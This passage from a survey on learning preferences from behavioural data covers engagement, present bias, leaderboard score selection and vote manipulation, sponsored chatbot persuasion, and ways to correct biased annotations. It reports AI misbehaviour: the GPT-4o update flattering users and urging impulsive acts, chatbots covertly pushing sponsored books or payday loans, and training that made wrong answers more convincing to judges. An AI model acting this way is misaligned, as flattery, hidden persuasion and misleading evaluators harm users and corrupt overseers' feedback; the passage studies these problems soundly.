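Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. They suggest several ways to find out why users have long sessions, most of which need data from outside the session.

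A platform could ask users how long they had wanted to stay. In the "harder to stop" row, users want five items and consume eight, which implies a p of 0.75. Asking whether people were more satisfied after long sessions is less reliable. In that row, longer sessions are more valuable on average, because a long session often means the user stayed interested for longer. A platform that relied on this correlation would miss the problem, even though its users get a value of 2 per session when they could get 5.

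Counting visitors also helps. When content becomes harder to stop consuming, people whose time is worth more stay away first. In the same row, someone whose time is worth 1.3 per item would gain 3.5 from the items they want and lose 3.9 on the rest, so they wouldn't visit. Longer sessions with fewer visitors are therefore a bad sign.

Finally, a platform could insert breaks. A user who is still interested will carry on after a break, while one who had lost interest but kept going gets a chance to leave. If many people leave straight after a break, the content was probably hard to stop using. All of this is theory, and the paper doesn't test any of it on real users.

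### What fitted models add

Other researchers have tried to estimate the two selves from data. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose using return visits. They assume that a satisfying session makes people more likely to return for a long time afterwards, while a merely gripping one has an effect that soon fades. In their simulations, the rate of return visits at time t after a session is

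base rate + 4a·exp(−4t) + b·exp(−t)

where a depends on how gripping the content was and b on how useful it was. After one unit of time, 2% of the gripping effect remains, compared with 37% of the useful one. If we know what each session contained, we can estimate which content produces the lasting effect.

They prove that the two effects can be separated with enough data, provided they fade at different speeds. In the simulations, the estimates became very poor when the speeds were equal. The proof also requires that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited earlier, a condition that any recommender learning from visits would violate.

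The method needs a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, which would help but would also hide differences between them.

A more serious problem is that habits last too. If someone opens an app every morning because they always have, the method will count this as lasting value, and the researchers explicitly leave long-term addiction out of their model. The method can also undervalue a site that gave people exactly what they wanted, since someone who finds a flat on a property website has no reason to come back.

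An experiment gives some reason to doubt that people return to platforms because they benefit. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared people who deactivated Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 US election with people who did so for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and a longer break from Instagram improved it by 0.04. These effects are small, and the index doesn't measure the news and contact that people also use social media for. But the results don't suggest that regular use was making people much happier.

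Anwar and colleagues combine choices with ratings instead. Each item has an "enrichment", its real value to the user, and a "temptation", its immediate appeal. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it afterwards, but people give enrichment more weight when rating.

Suppose a documentary has enrichment 8 and temptation 2, while a reality show has 4 and 8. When choosing, a viewer gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation 0.75, so the documentary scores 3.5 and the show 7. When rating, the viewer uses the opposite weights, so the documentary scores 6.5 and the show 5. The viewer picks the show but would rate the documentary higher. If we know the weights, we can recover each programme's enrichment and temptation from its two scores. If we wrongly assume that ratings reflect only enrichment, we estimate the difference in enrichment between the programmes as 1.5 instead of 4.

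The researchers applied this to MovieLens, a website where about 201,000 people have left 32 million film ratings. The ratings are real, but the site has no record of which films people were offered and didn't choose, so the researchers simulated those choices. They also assumed that temptation has no effect on MovieLens ratings. This is debatable, since people may rate classics highly because they feel they ought to.

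They then simulated 50 rounds of viewing, treating the fitted model as the truth. Their recommender gave viewers more enrichment than recommenders based only on ratings or only on clicks, so the method works if people behave as the model assumes. Testing this would require real choices and an independent measure of whether people were glad they made them.

Users may try to steer the algorithm, which these models don't account for. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose the singer's music keeps them listening for ten songs at a time and calm music for four. An algorithm that maximises listening will favour the singer unless the user turns the singer down more than 60% of the time. Only users who look far enough ahead will find this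 worthwhile, but a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to express disinterest, makes steering much easier. Steering also makes logs harder to interpret, because a user may skip a song they like to influence what comes next.

### Complexity that looks like impatience

People may choose immediate rewards over larger, later ones for reasons other than present bias. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2023) argues that much apparent impatience comes from the difficulty of working out what a delayed reward is worth. The researchers asked people to value immediate payments that were reduced by a fixed percentage several times. Nobody had to wait, so impatience couldn't affect the answers. People still made the same kinds of errors as in choices about delayed payments, and their errors in valuing the immediate payments strongly predicted their choices about delayed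 ones.

Suppose, for example, that someone values money 1% less for each month they have to wait. They should then value 100 dollars at 99 dollars if it arrives in a month and at about 89 if it arrives in a year. But they find the calculation hard, so they answer halfway between the correct value and a cautious guess of 70, which gives 84.50 and about 79. At face value, these answers imply that the first month of waiting reduces the value by 15.5%, and each of the next eleven by only about 0.6%. Present bias produces the same pattern of a steep drop for any delay at all, followed by a gentle decline. An analyst who estimated β from these answers would therefore find strong present bias, even though this person has none.

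The same confusion can arise on a platform. A viewer who picks a 30-second clip over a documentary may be giving in to temptation, or may be unsure whether the documentary will be worth an hour. Both cases produce the same log entry but call for different remedies. An unsure viewer would benefit from a better description, whereas a tempted viewer might prefer not to see the clip at all.

Asking viewers in advance helps to separate difficulty from present bias. If the options are described the same way in the afternoon and the evening, difficulty should favour the clip both times, while present bias should favour it mainly in the evening. The test is imperfect because people are more tired in the evening and may find the same comparison harder. A platform could also give a clear summary of the documentary to randomly chosen viewers, without changing the timing. If more of them then choose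 the documentary, difficulty was probably part of the problem, unless the summary made it more tempting.

### What logs reveal about passivity

Passivity is easier to detect, as long as the log records what started each item. Each entry could include whether the viewer or autoplay started the item, whether an option was already selected, and when the viewer last touched the screen. These fields would identify passive choices but not unwanted ones.

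Switching autoplay off for a random group, as in the Netflix experiment, also helps to distinguish passivity from temptation, because viewers who badly want another episode can still press play. The viewing that disappears probably happened only because the next episode started by itself, while the viewing that remains may reflect either enjoyment or temptation.

A platform could learn more by comparing types of content. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a platform that introduces autoplay and finds that viewing of celebrity gossip rises much more than viewing of science videos. The platform might then rely less on watch time when estimating how much people value gossip. They suggest treating embedded videos similarly, because people come across them on other sites without having decided to visit the platform.

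The order of items on a screen works partly like a default, since people usually start at the top and stop before the end. In a third experiment, Agan and colleagues showed some participants films in random order and others films ranked by a recommender trained on hurried choices. Those who saw the ranking chose own-group films more often. If a platform trains its next recommender on these choices, it will count the effect of its own ranking as evidence of what people like. To correct for this, the platform has to log everything the person saw, in order, as well as what they clicked.

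Actions within the same log also differ in how much thought they take. Agan and colleagues asked 576 adults about their behaviour on social media, streaming services and shopping sites, and found large differences in how carefully people said they considered each action. They also cite a New York Times report that TikTok ranked videos by a weighted combination of predicted likes, comments and playing time. Letting a video play takes less thought than writing a comment, but the reported formula doesn't account for this difference. More careful actions are not always better evidence of preference, though, because people also comment on videos that made them angry.

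### Account age and the users who left

Account age is an obvious but poor measure of a user's experience in a log. Someone with a new account may have used the service for years under another name, and several members of a household may share an old account.

Comparing new accounts with old ones also doesn't separate the effect of users learning from the effect of some users leaving. Suppose 1,000 people join a platform. Half of them click on sensational headlines 60% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, so the average is 40%. Over the next year, two thirds of the first group become dissatisfied and leave, while everyone in the second group stays. The average among the remaining users is now 30%. It looks as if people have learned to resist sensational headlines, although no individual user's click rate has changed.

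Following the same accounts over time avoids this mistake, but a user's choices may still improve because the recommender has learned to offer better options. To rule this out, a platform could occasionally show new and long-standing users the same randomly chosen items. Choices may also change because tastes shift with age or circumstances, or because long use has built habits rather than better judgment.

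Some logs record feedback directly, as when a shopper returns an item. But a viewer who stays up too late may feel tired the next day without blaming any particular video, and the log won't show the tiredness. Where data on returns, refunds and cancelled subscriptions exist, they are therefore better signs of users' learning than years of membership.

### Comparing engagement with stated wishes

Several recent studies compare what people say they want to see with engagement data. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults put together news feeds according to their own preferences. These feeds overlapped less with an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds did, so participants often placed the posts at the top of the engagement feed lower in their own. But if the engagement figures came from other users, part of the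 gap may reflect differences between people rather than a conflict within them.

*Compass* (2026) describes a field study of a feed that follows users' stated wishes about what to see more of and what to avoid. Compared with another system that also filtered out unwanted content, the feed showed users significantly more of what they had asked for, and they spent a significantly larger share of their watch time on that content. This suggests that people do watch what they ask for, rather than naming worthy topics and then ignoring them.

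Part of the increase in watch time, though, comes simply from showing people more of the requested videos. If the share of requested videos in a feed doubles from 20% to 40%, their share of watch time will double too, even if people watch every video for equally long. We would need to know how long people spent on each requested video they saw to tell whether they found those videos more engaging. We would also have to ask them again afterwards whether they were glad to have watched them.

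A larger experiment suggests that a feed can stop ranking posts purely by engagement without becoming less enjoyable. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports on an eight-week experiment that randomly assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to one of three ranking systems, one of which imitated the engagement-based rankings of major platforms. Diversifying the feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. So if people engage with toxic posts, it is probably not because those posts make the platform more enjoyable. All participants were Democrats or Republicans who had been active on Bluesky during the 2024 election, so they may care more about politics than most users do.

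What people say they want depends on how they are asked. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants described what they wanted in an interview, and the researchers built a feed from their answers. These participants preferred the new feed 48% of the time and a baseline 29% of the time. Participants who stated their wishes through a structured manual process preferred the resulting feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28% of the time. A platform that tried only the manual process might have concluded that asking people what they want makes little difference.

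## Cases in which interested parties shaped the feedback

Platforms earn money from the behaviour they record, so they are rarely neutral about it. Developers whose models people rate also have an interest in the result, as do annotators who earn a fixed sum per task. In a few cases, public evidence shows how such interests affected the feedback.

### A model that pleased its raters

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

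ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. For this GPT‑4o update, OpenAI added these ratings to the reward signals that determine which answers training makes more likely. The company says that such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

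A modest change in weights can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while thumbs ratings score the flattering answer 3 points higher. The candid answer leads by 0.6 points if the thumbs ratings carry a tenth of the weight, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 if they carry three tenths.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone set out to manipulate users. OpenAI wanted people to like its product, training favoured answers that people liked, and agreeing with people is one way to get them to like an answer. Similarly, in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training made wrong answers more convincing to the same judges.

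Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users. Their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage all seemed favourable, so the flattery looked like success. But this was hardly an independent check, because a model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them. Some expert testers did say that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

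The company calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each of several changes "may have" contributed, so we can't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. It gives no vote counts, so we can't tell how many thumbs-up went to flattery. We also don't know how often a milder version of the problem goes unnoticed.

### Honest votes and selected scores

The best-known public ranking of AI models comes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Arena has also sold evaluation services to AI developers since September 2025 and that investors valued the company at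 $3.1 billion in October 2026. Arena therefore has potential customers among the companies it ranks, which is a possible conflict of interest but not evidence of wrongdoing.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could test several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. Choosing which score to publish can inflate it even if every voter is honest, because a score based on a limited number of votes reflects luck as well as quality, and the highest of several scores tends to be a lucky one.

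To demonstrate this, the researchers secretly submitted the same model twice. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the gap is ordinary statistical noise because the margins of error overlap. That is true, but publishing only the highest score takes advantage of that noise. With margins of about 21 points, publishing the better of two identical entries adds about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 adds about 22.

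Arena puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in. This is compatible with the researchers' result, because luck matters less with more votes, and the selection doesn't affect votes cast after it. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions, and Arena thinks it is good for developers to learn which version people prefer.

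Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Singh and several co-authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking, as the paper discloses. They say only a few developers knew they could test many versions, while Arena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone.

Singh and colleagues found evidence of the selection by collecting battles from January to March 2025 and reconstructing the list of versions that entered the site and then disappeared. Individual votes would not reveal it. They did not have the private versions' final scores, so they could count the tests but not measure how much any developer gained.

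A related problem emerged with Llama 4 in April 2025. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta's entry was a version customised "to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the publicly available version. The voters may well have been sincere, but they were judging a different model from the one people could download.

Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several private versions of a model. If a developer releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This helps correct scores that were high by chance, but not scores that are high because the model was tailored to voters' tastes.

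### Suspicious votes

Votes can also be dishonest. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates from simulations that roughly a thousand votes could alter Arena's ranking if the site had no defences. Arena said at the time that it knew of no real attempts, and it worked with the researchers on countermeasures. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations on public data that votes on other models can change a model's rank, because its score depends on how strong its opponents seem. These simulations are not evidence that anyone has manipulated the rankings.

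Someone with an interest in a ranking may not need to influence many voters when the leading models are nearly tied. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed which model ranked first by removing 2 of 57,477 votes. They had searched for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would almost certainly have made no difference.

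In *Unusual voting pattern detected (Dec 29th)*, Pendrokar, a maintainer of a smaller site that ranks synthetic voices, reported about 500 votes against a model called Kokoro in a single day, all on a few pairs of samples. Visitor numbers had not risen much, so Pendrokar doubted that the votes were genuine. The post does not identify the voter or a motive, and a rival, a prankster or a faulty script could have produced the same pattern.

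A burst of votes can also have an innocent explanation. Rashad's *On the integrity of the Arabic TTS Arena leaderboard* describes a day when one voice model won 91 of 92 comparisons. Chance is not a plausible cause, since even a model that normally won 90% of the time would do this well in fewer than one in a thousand sets of 92. A proposed filter would have dropped the model from second place to fifteenth. But the reviewers concluded that the votes were legitimate because the model was especially good at Saudi and Gulf Arabic. They kept all the votes and added separate rankings by dialect. Their explanation is plausible but not certain, since there was little data on the model's Gulf Arabic from other days.

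### Annotators who ask a chatbot

Paid annotators can finish sooner if they let a language model do the work. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) still cites this figure, which is too old to establish the current rate. Models have since improved and far more people use them, but some researchers now forbid their use. The estimate also concerns writing, and people may be less tempted to use a chatbot when they only have to click on the better of two answers.

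Copied clicks are harder to detect than copied text, which may resemble a model's usual style. Suppose annotators working alone agree with a model's choices 65% of the time, and 35% of them start copying those choices. Agreement with the model then rises to 77%, and a developer might think the model had become better at predicting human preferences. Agreement among the annotators, the usual check on quality, would rise too.

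These annotators want to save time and may not care which answer wins. But if they use a company's chatbot to judge that company's answers, the company's models are partly grading themselves. This also happens with suggested labels, but here it happens without anyone's knowledge.

### Sponsored recommendations

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Megbízhatunk-e a chatbot ajánlásában, ha közben reklámbevételt termel?* (2026). The company says the ads are separate from ChatGPT's answers and do not influence them. If a chatbot instead promotes a product within its advice, a user's choice or rating could reflect the promotion. The evidence on that kind of advertising comes from experiments, not from a known case of sponsored advice contaminating preference data.

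In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so these were no better than the others on average. Some participants used a search engine and the rest talked to a chatbot.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
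|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot displayed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% |

A preference learner trained on the persuaded choices would greatly overrate the sponsored books. If we treat each choice as one among five books, one of them sponsored, the sponsored book wins 61.2% of the time and each of the others 9.7%. The Bradley-Terry model for several options would therefore score the sponsored book 1.84 points above the others, although the true average gap is zero.

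Only 22.3% of participants in the ordinary persuasion group reported noticing any bias. In *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (The Media Online, 2026), researchers describe their smaller study of 179 people, which also found that most participants did not recognise the influence of advertising embedded in a chatbot's answers.

### Why persuasion is hard to see in a choice

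With the other markers, something about the choice may look wrong. For instance, a person may leave a default untouched or give a different answer a week later. But someone who has been persuaded may choose actively and quickly, because the recommendation saves them from comparing the options, and then stand by the choice.

Salvi and colleagues tested the last of these by offering participants a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable differences between the groups. Chatbot users were no more or less confident than search users that the book suited them. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share who kept the book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, so most of those who had kept it kept it again. Repeating the question would therefore have identified few of the choices that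 resulted from persuasion.

This stability also makes it less clear that the choices were mistakes. Many participants probably switched between books they would have liked about equally, so they lost little. But their choices are still better evidence of which book had a sponsor than of which book they preferred, and a system that learned from them would recommend sponsored books to everyone else.

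### Evidence from outside the choice

In the book experiment, the same chatbots with the same display had a much larger effect once the researchers told them to promote certain books. Tracing an influence to its source therefore requires a record of what instructions the system had and who paid, not only of what the chatbot recommended.

If these are unavailable, the conversation may offer clues. When the chatbots tried to persuade, they described sponsored books in 67 more words on average and were far more likely to attach warnings to the other books. A log that records only the purchase omits this evidence. The clues are not conclusive, because an honest adviser also says more about a book that suits the reader.

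Sponsorship labels are easier to use, and they may help a developer more than they help the person choosing. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% in the labelled group could be due to chance. But if the company discloses its sponsors honestly, the developer can still use stored labels to find choices to examine.

Checking for coordinated timing mainly helps detect fake votes. TTS Arena's *Voting* explains that the site scores votes for risk using timing and device signals, looks for groups of linked accounts that favour one model, and excludes suspicious votes from the ranking. As the Arabic case shows, such a rule could easily exclude votes from a real group with shared tastes. It would also miss a persuasive chatbot, which influences each customer separately and so never produces a burst of feedback.

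Comparing people exposed to an influence with people who weren't shows how large its effect was. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people who chose sponsored books by 34.4 percentage points over neutral descriptions, so at least 56% of the sponsored choices in the persuasion group would not have happened without that instruction. The comparison can't identify which participants were persuaded, and it is this clear only because the researchers assigned people to groups at random. On a real platform, people who see an advertisement often differ from those who don't, since advertisers target likely buyers.

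The same comparison works when AI models make the choices. HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 medical scenarios, with and without a drug advertisement before each one. The models chose the advertised drug 48% of the time with the advertisement and 35% without it. They mentioned the advertisement in only 30% of their responses, so a developer who relied on their explanations would have missed much of its influence. This matters for preference data wherever a model supplies the ratings or an annotator consults one without disclosing it.

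### When influence is a warning sign

One might object that every choice is influenced by something. Friends recommend films, teachers shape our tastes, and any list puts something first. If influence alone made choices unreliable, preference learners would have no reliable data.

Influence is usually considered suspicious when the adviser has a conflict of interest or the advice is misleading. Princeton researcher Ryan Liu, interviewed by Yashee in *As chatbots serve ads, what is the conflict*, describes a conflict as the company and the user wanting different things from the chatbot. Liu and colleagues tested how language models respond when people in financial trouble ask for help and a payday lender is a sponsor. All but one of the models recommended the high-cost loans more than 60% of the time. The lender profits from these loans, which may trap borrowers in debt.

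Advice can give a wrong overall impression even when every sentence in it is true. In the book experiment, the chatbots rarely made outright fabrications, but they often praised the sponsored books while describing the others flatly or warning about them. To detect this, a developer has to compare how the chatbot treated the different options, since checking each claim separately would miss it.

A conflict of interest can exist without bad advice. The drug advertisements did not lead models to recommend more treatments that lacked evidence, so they seem to have mostly shifted choices between reasonable options. A company may also recommend its own product because it is the best one. A conflict alone is therefore a reason to look for a comparison with unexposed people. If the advice was also one-sided, there is a much stronger reason to doubt that the choice shows what the person wanted. The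 GPT-4o update is harder to classify because no sponsor was involved and OpenAI did not want the flattery, but some of the reassurance was misleading and users' approval of it still entered the company's data as a preference.

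## Filtering, reweighting and modelling marked data

A developer may suspect some records because a chatbot had an incentive to favour a sponsor, or because the answers were too long to check. There are three main ways to treat such records. Filtering removes them. Reweighting keeps them but gives them less weight. Modelling keeps them at full weight and adds the suspected error to the formula that links preferences to choices. Which method works best depends on what went wrong, and developers often can't tell that from the records alone.

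### One dataset, three treatments

Suppose annotators compare a concise answer with a long one in 1,000 cases. The developer has marked 400 of these as hard because their questions require technical knowledge. Annotators choose the concise answer in 60% of the 600 easy cases (360 choices) and 45% of the hard ones (180 choices). The developer wants to know how often people really prefer the concise answer across all 1,000 cases.

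Pooling everything gives 540 choices out of 1,000, or 54%. Filtering out the hard cases gives 60%.

Reweighting multiplies each record's term in the training sum by a weight w(z), where z is the marker. If easy cases have a weight of 1 and hard cases a weight of one half, the estimate is

(360 + 90) / (600 + 200) = 56.25%

Modelling changes the Bradley-Terry formula to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), with x = β(z)(u_A − u_B) + γ(z)b

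Here β measures how closely choices follow preferences and is unrelated to the β of present bias. Noise lowers β, which pulls choice probabilities towards 50%. γ is the strength of a directional bias, and b represents the feature it favours. In this example, b is 1 if A is the longer answer and −1 if B is. For easy cases the developer assumes β = 1 and γ = 0, which gives the ordinary model.

The quantity x is the log-odds of choosing A, which is 0.41 for a 60% share and −0.20 for a 45% share. If people really prefer the concise answer 60% of the time in hard cases too, errors must account for the difference of −0.61. Noise alone can't explain this difference, because lowering β moves the 60% share towards 50% but never below it. If β is still 1, the bias is −0.61. Removing it gives 60% both for the hard cases and overall, the same as filtering.

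But people may want a fuller explanation when a question is hard. If they really prefer the concise answer in only half of the hard cases, the bias is −0.20 and the true total is

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 50% = 56%

They may even prefer it in exactly 45% of hard cases, in which case there is no bias to correct. The table shows how far each method's estimate is from the true total, in percentage points.

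| Real preference for concise answers in hard cases | Bias in log-odds | True total | Pooling | Half weight | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.61 | 60% | −6 | −3.75 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.20 | 56% | −2 | +0.25 | +4 |
| 45% | 0 | 54% | 0 | +2.25 | +6 |

The recorded choices are the same in all three rows. If the real preference is 50%, filtering is worse than leaving the data alone, and half weight is almost right, but only by luck.

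The developer needs an outside measurement to decide between the rows. For example, they could have other people judge a random sample of the hard cases, with more time and better sources. With 400 judgments, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 60% from 50%. The developer could then apply the estimated bias to the many hard cases that nobody rechecked.

Even if we know the real preference, we can't tell how the error divides between noise and bias. If the real preference is 60% and β is one half, preference contributes only 0.20 to the log-odds, so the bias b must be −0.40 instead of the −0.61 it would be if β were 1. The developer can separate the two by looking at hard cases in which both answers are equally long, so that b is 0. An answer that 60% of people prefer should then win 60% of the time if β is 1, and 55% if β is one half.

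### Why a smaller weight leaves the bias in place

Lowering the weight of the hard cases to a quarter gives an estimate of 57.9%, and lowering it to a tenth gives 59.1%. If the true figure is 60%, the estimate reaches it only when the weight is zero, which is the same as filtering the hard cases out, because they pull the estimate down at any higher weight.

The effect on a real reward model may be weaker still. A reward model reads the prompt, so it may learn to recognise hard questions and fit them separately. Halving their weight would then make almost no difference, because 90 choices out of 200 imply the same 45% as 180 out of 400. Reweighting changes the model's predictions for hard questions only to the extent that the model applies what it learns from easy questions to hard ones. Filtering removes the hard questions, so its effect on those predictions depends entirely on what the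 model carries over from the easy ones.

Weighting annotators by their consistency can make a bias worse. Ghafouri and colleagues propose multiplying each annotator's part of the training sum by a reliability score, based on how consistently the person answers over time and across different wordings and orders. Suppose the 45% in the hard cases arises because a quarter of the annotators always choose the longer answer, while the rest judge on the merits and choose the concise answer 60% of the time. When asked twice, the annotators with the length habit repeat their choice every time, while the others do so only 52% of the time. Weighting by these rates lowers the concise answer's share from 45% to 37%, further from the 60% among annotators who judge on the merits. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest using each annotator's worst consistency score instead of the average, but this would not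 reduce the weight of annotators who always choose the longer answer, because they are consistent on every check.

The weight in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* works differently. It is the probability that a record reports the annotator's true preference and not the opposite. If 60% of people prefer the concise answer and the weight is 0.75, the model expects

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%

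of recorded choices to favour it. Below one half, a record counts as evidence for the answer the annotator rejected. A weight of 0.25 would fit the hard cases perfectly, since it predicts 45%. But it would also mean that annotators usually report the reverse of what they want, which is the implausible mirror-image explanation that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It would also go wrong whenever the long answer really is better. A habit of picking long answers makes those choices right more often, and reversing them would turn correct records into mistakes. The model with γ avoids this problem because its bias favours the longer answer whether or not that answer is better.

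A developer can also let an algorithm find the weights. *DORM* (2025) adjusts them repeatedly to maximise performance on a separate validation set. With 50,000 comparisons, it trained a reward model that scored 90.5% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, matching models trained on much more data. However, the method depends heavily on the validation set. If the people who labelled that set also favour long answers, the algorithm will give more weight to records in which the longer answer was chosen.

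### Right and wrong models of error

Most modelling methods adjust β. It is common to give each annotator a separate value, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues, 2026) estimates these values together with the options' scores.

Modelling annotators' noise with a parameter β can undo its effect, which giving their choices a smaller weight can't. If annotators with a β of one half choose an answer 60% of the time, the log-odds of their choices are 0.41. Dividing by β gives 0.81, so the model's estimate is that people would choose the answer 69% of the time without the extra noise. Giving the same annotators half weight would still treat their choices as evidence for 60%.

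The workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry model to account for how well an annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) examined how much it matters to model people's errors correctly. They simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's goals well enough to check an inference against them. Each simulated person had goals and a flaw, such as shortsightedness, excessive optimism or random error. An observer watched the person act and tried to infer the goals.

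If the observer knew a person's flaw, that person's behaviour was often more informative than a rational person's. In one simulation, a farsighted driver merges between two cars no matter how much they care about speed, so the observer learns nothing about that preference. A shortsighted driver who cares a lot about speed goes off the road to overtake. With four possible preferences, the observer's initial uncertainty was 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4). Watching the most farsighted driver reduced it only to 1.383, while watching the most shortsighted one reduced it to 0.690, roughly the same as narrowing four possibilities down to two.

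Preference learners already benefit from people's errors, because the frequency of errors shows how strong a preference is. Someone who never makes a mistake always picks the better answer, whether it is slightly better or far better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a noisy chooser picks the better answer 52% of the time when the gap in scores is 0.1 and 95% of the time when the gap is 3.

When the observer modelled systematically biased people as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess. The same can happen in the example with 1,000 cases. If the real preference in hard cases is 60% and the developer allows for noise but not bias, the estimate stays at 45%, 15 points too low. A developer who ignored the hard cases and assumed an even split would be off by only 10 points.

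The model doesn't have to be exact. In many of the simulations, an observer who knew the type of flaw but not its strength still did better than one who assumed noise. In the example, correcting for half of the true bias gives an estimate of 53%, and correcting for twice the true bias gives 73%. Both are closer to the true value of 60% than the uncorrected estimate of 45% is. But correcting for a bias only helps if the bias exists. If people really prefer the long answer in hard cases, any correction for length makes the estimate worse.

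Chan and colleagues worked mostly with small artificial environments and gave each simulated person one precisely defined flaw. When they compared these people with rational ones, they set each flaw to its most informative strength. Their warning about using the wrong model of a person seems more relevant to preference data than their finding that irrationality can help, since real annotators have several flaws at once and nobody knows the formulas that describe them.

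A promising extension is to model what evaluators believe an AI system did, since they may be mistaken. Suppose an evaluator approves a program because they wrongly believe it passed its tests. The approval shows that they want a program that passes its tests, but is little evidence that they want this one. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes this approach for interpreting feedback, and analyses when the person's goals remain ambiguous even with such a model.

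### Response time and strength of preference

Annotation software can record how long each choice took at almost no cost. Psychologists often interpret this time with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to decide. The running total drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the gap d between the two scores, but it also fluctuates randomly. The person chooses A when the total reaches a threshold a, or B when it reaches −a. The model implies

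probability of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ad))

mean decision time = a · tanh(ad) / d

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. With a threshold of 1, this gives the following figures.

| Gap between the options | Chooses the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

People answer faster when their preference is stronger. It would take many choices to distinguish a preference gap of 2 from a gap of 4, but the mean response time halves as the gap grows from 2 to 4. Response time is much less informative about weak preferences. If the gap doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the better option's share of choices rises from 55% to 60%, but the mean response time falls by only about 1%. Response time therefore adds the most information when the direction of the preference is already clear,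 and the least in close cases, where a developer has more reason for doubt.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, built a training method on this model. It first roughly estimates the scores and the expected response times, then fits the final scores using a formula in which small errors in these estimates mostly cancel out. They prove that for a simple linear reward model, the error of choice-only training grows exponentially as preferences get stronger, while the error of their method grows much more slowly.

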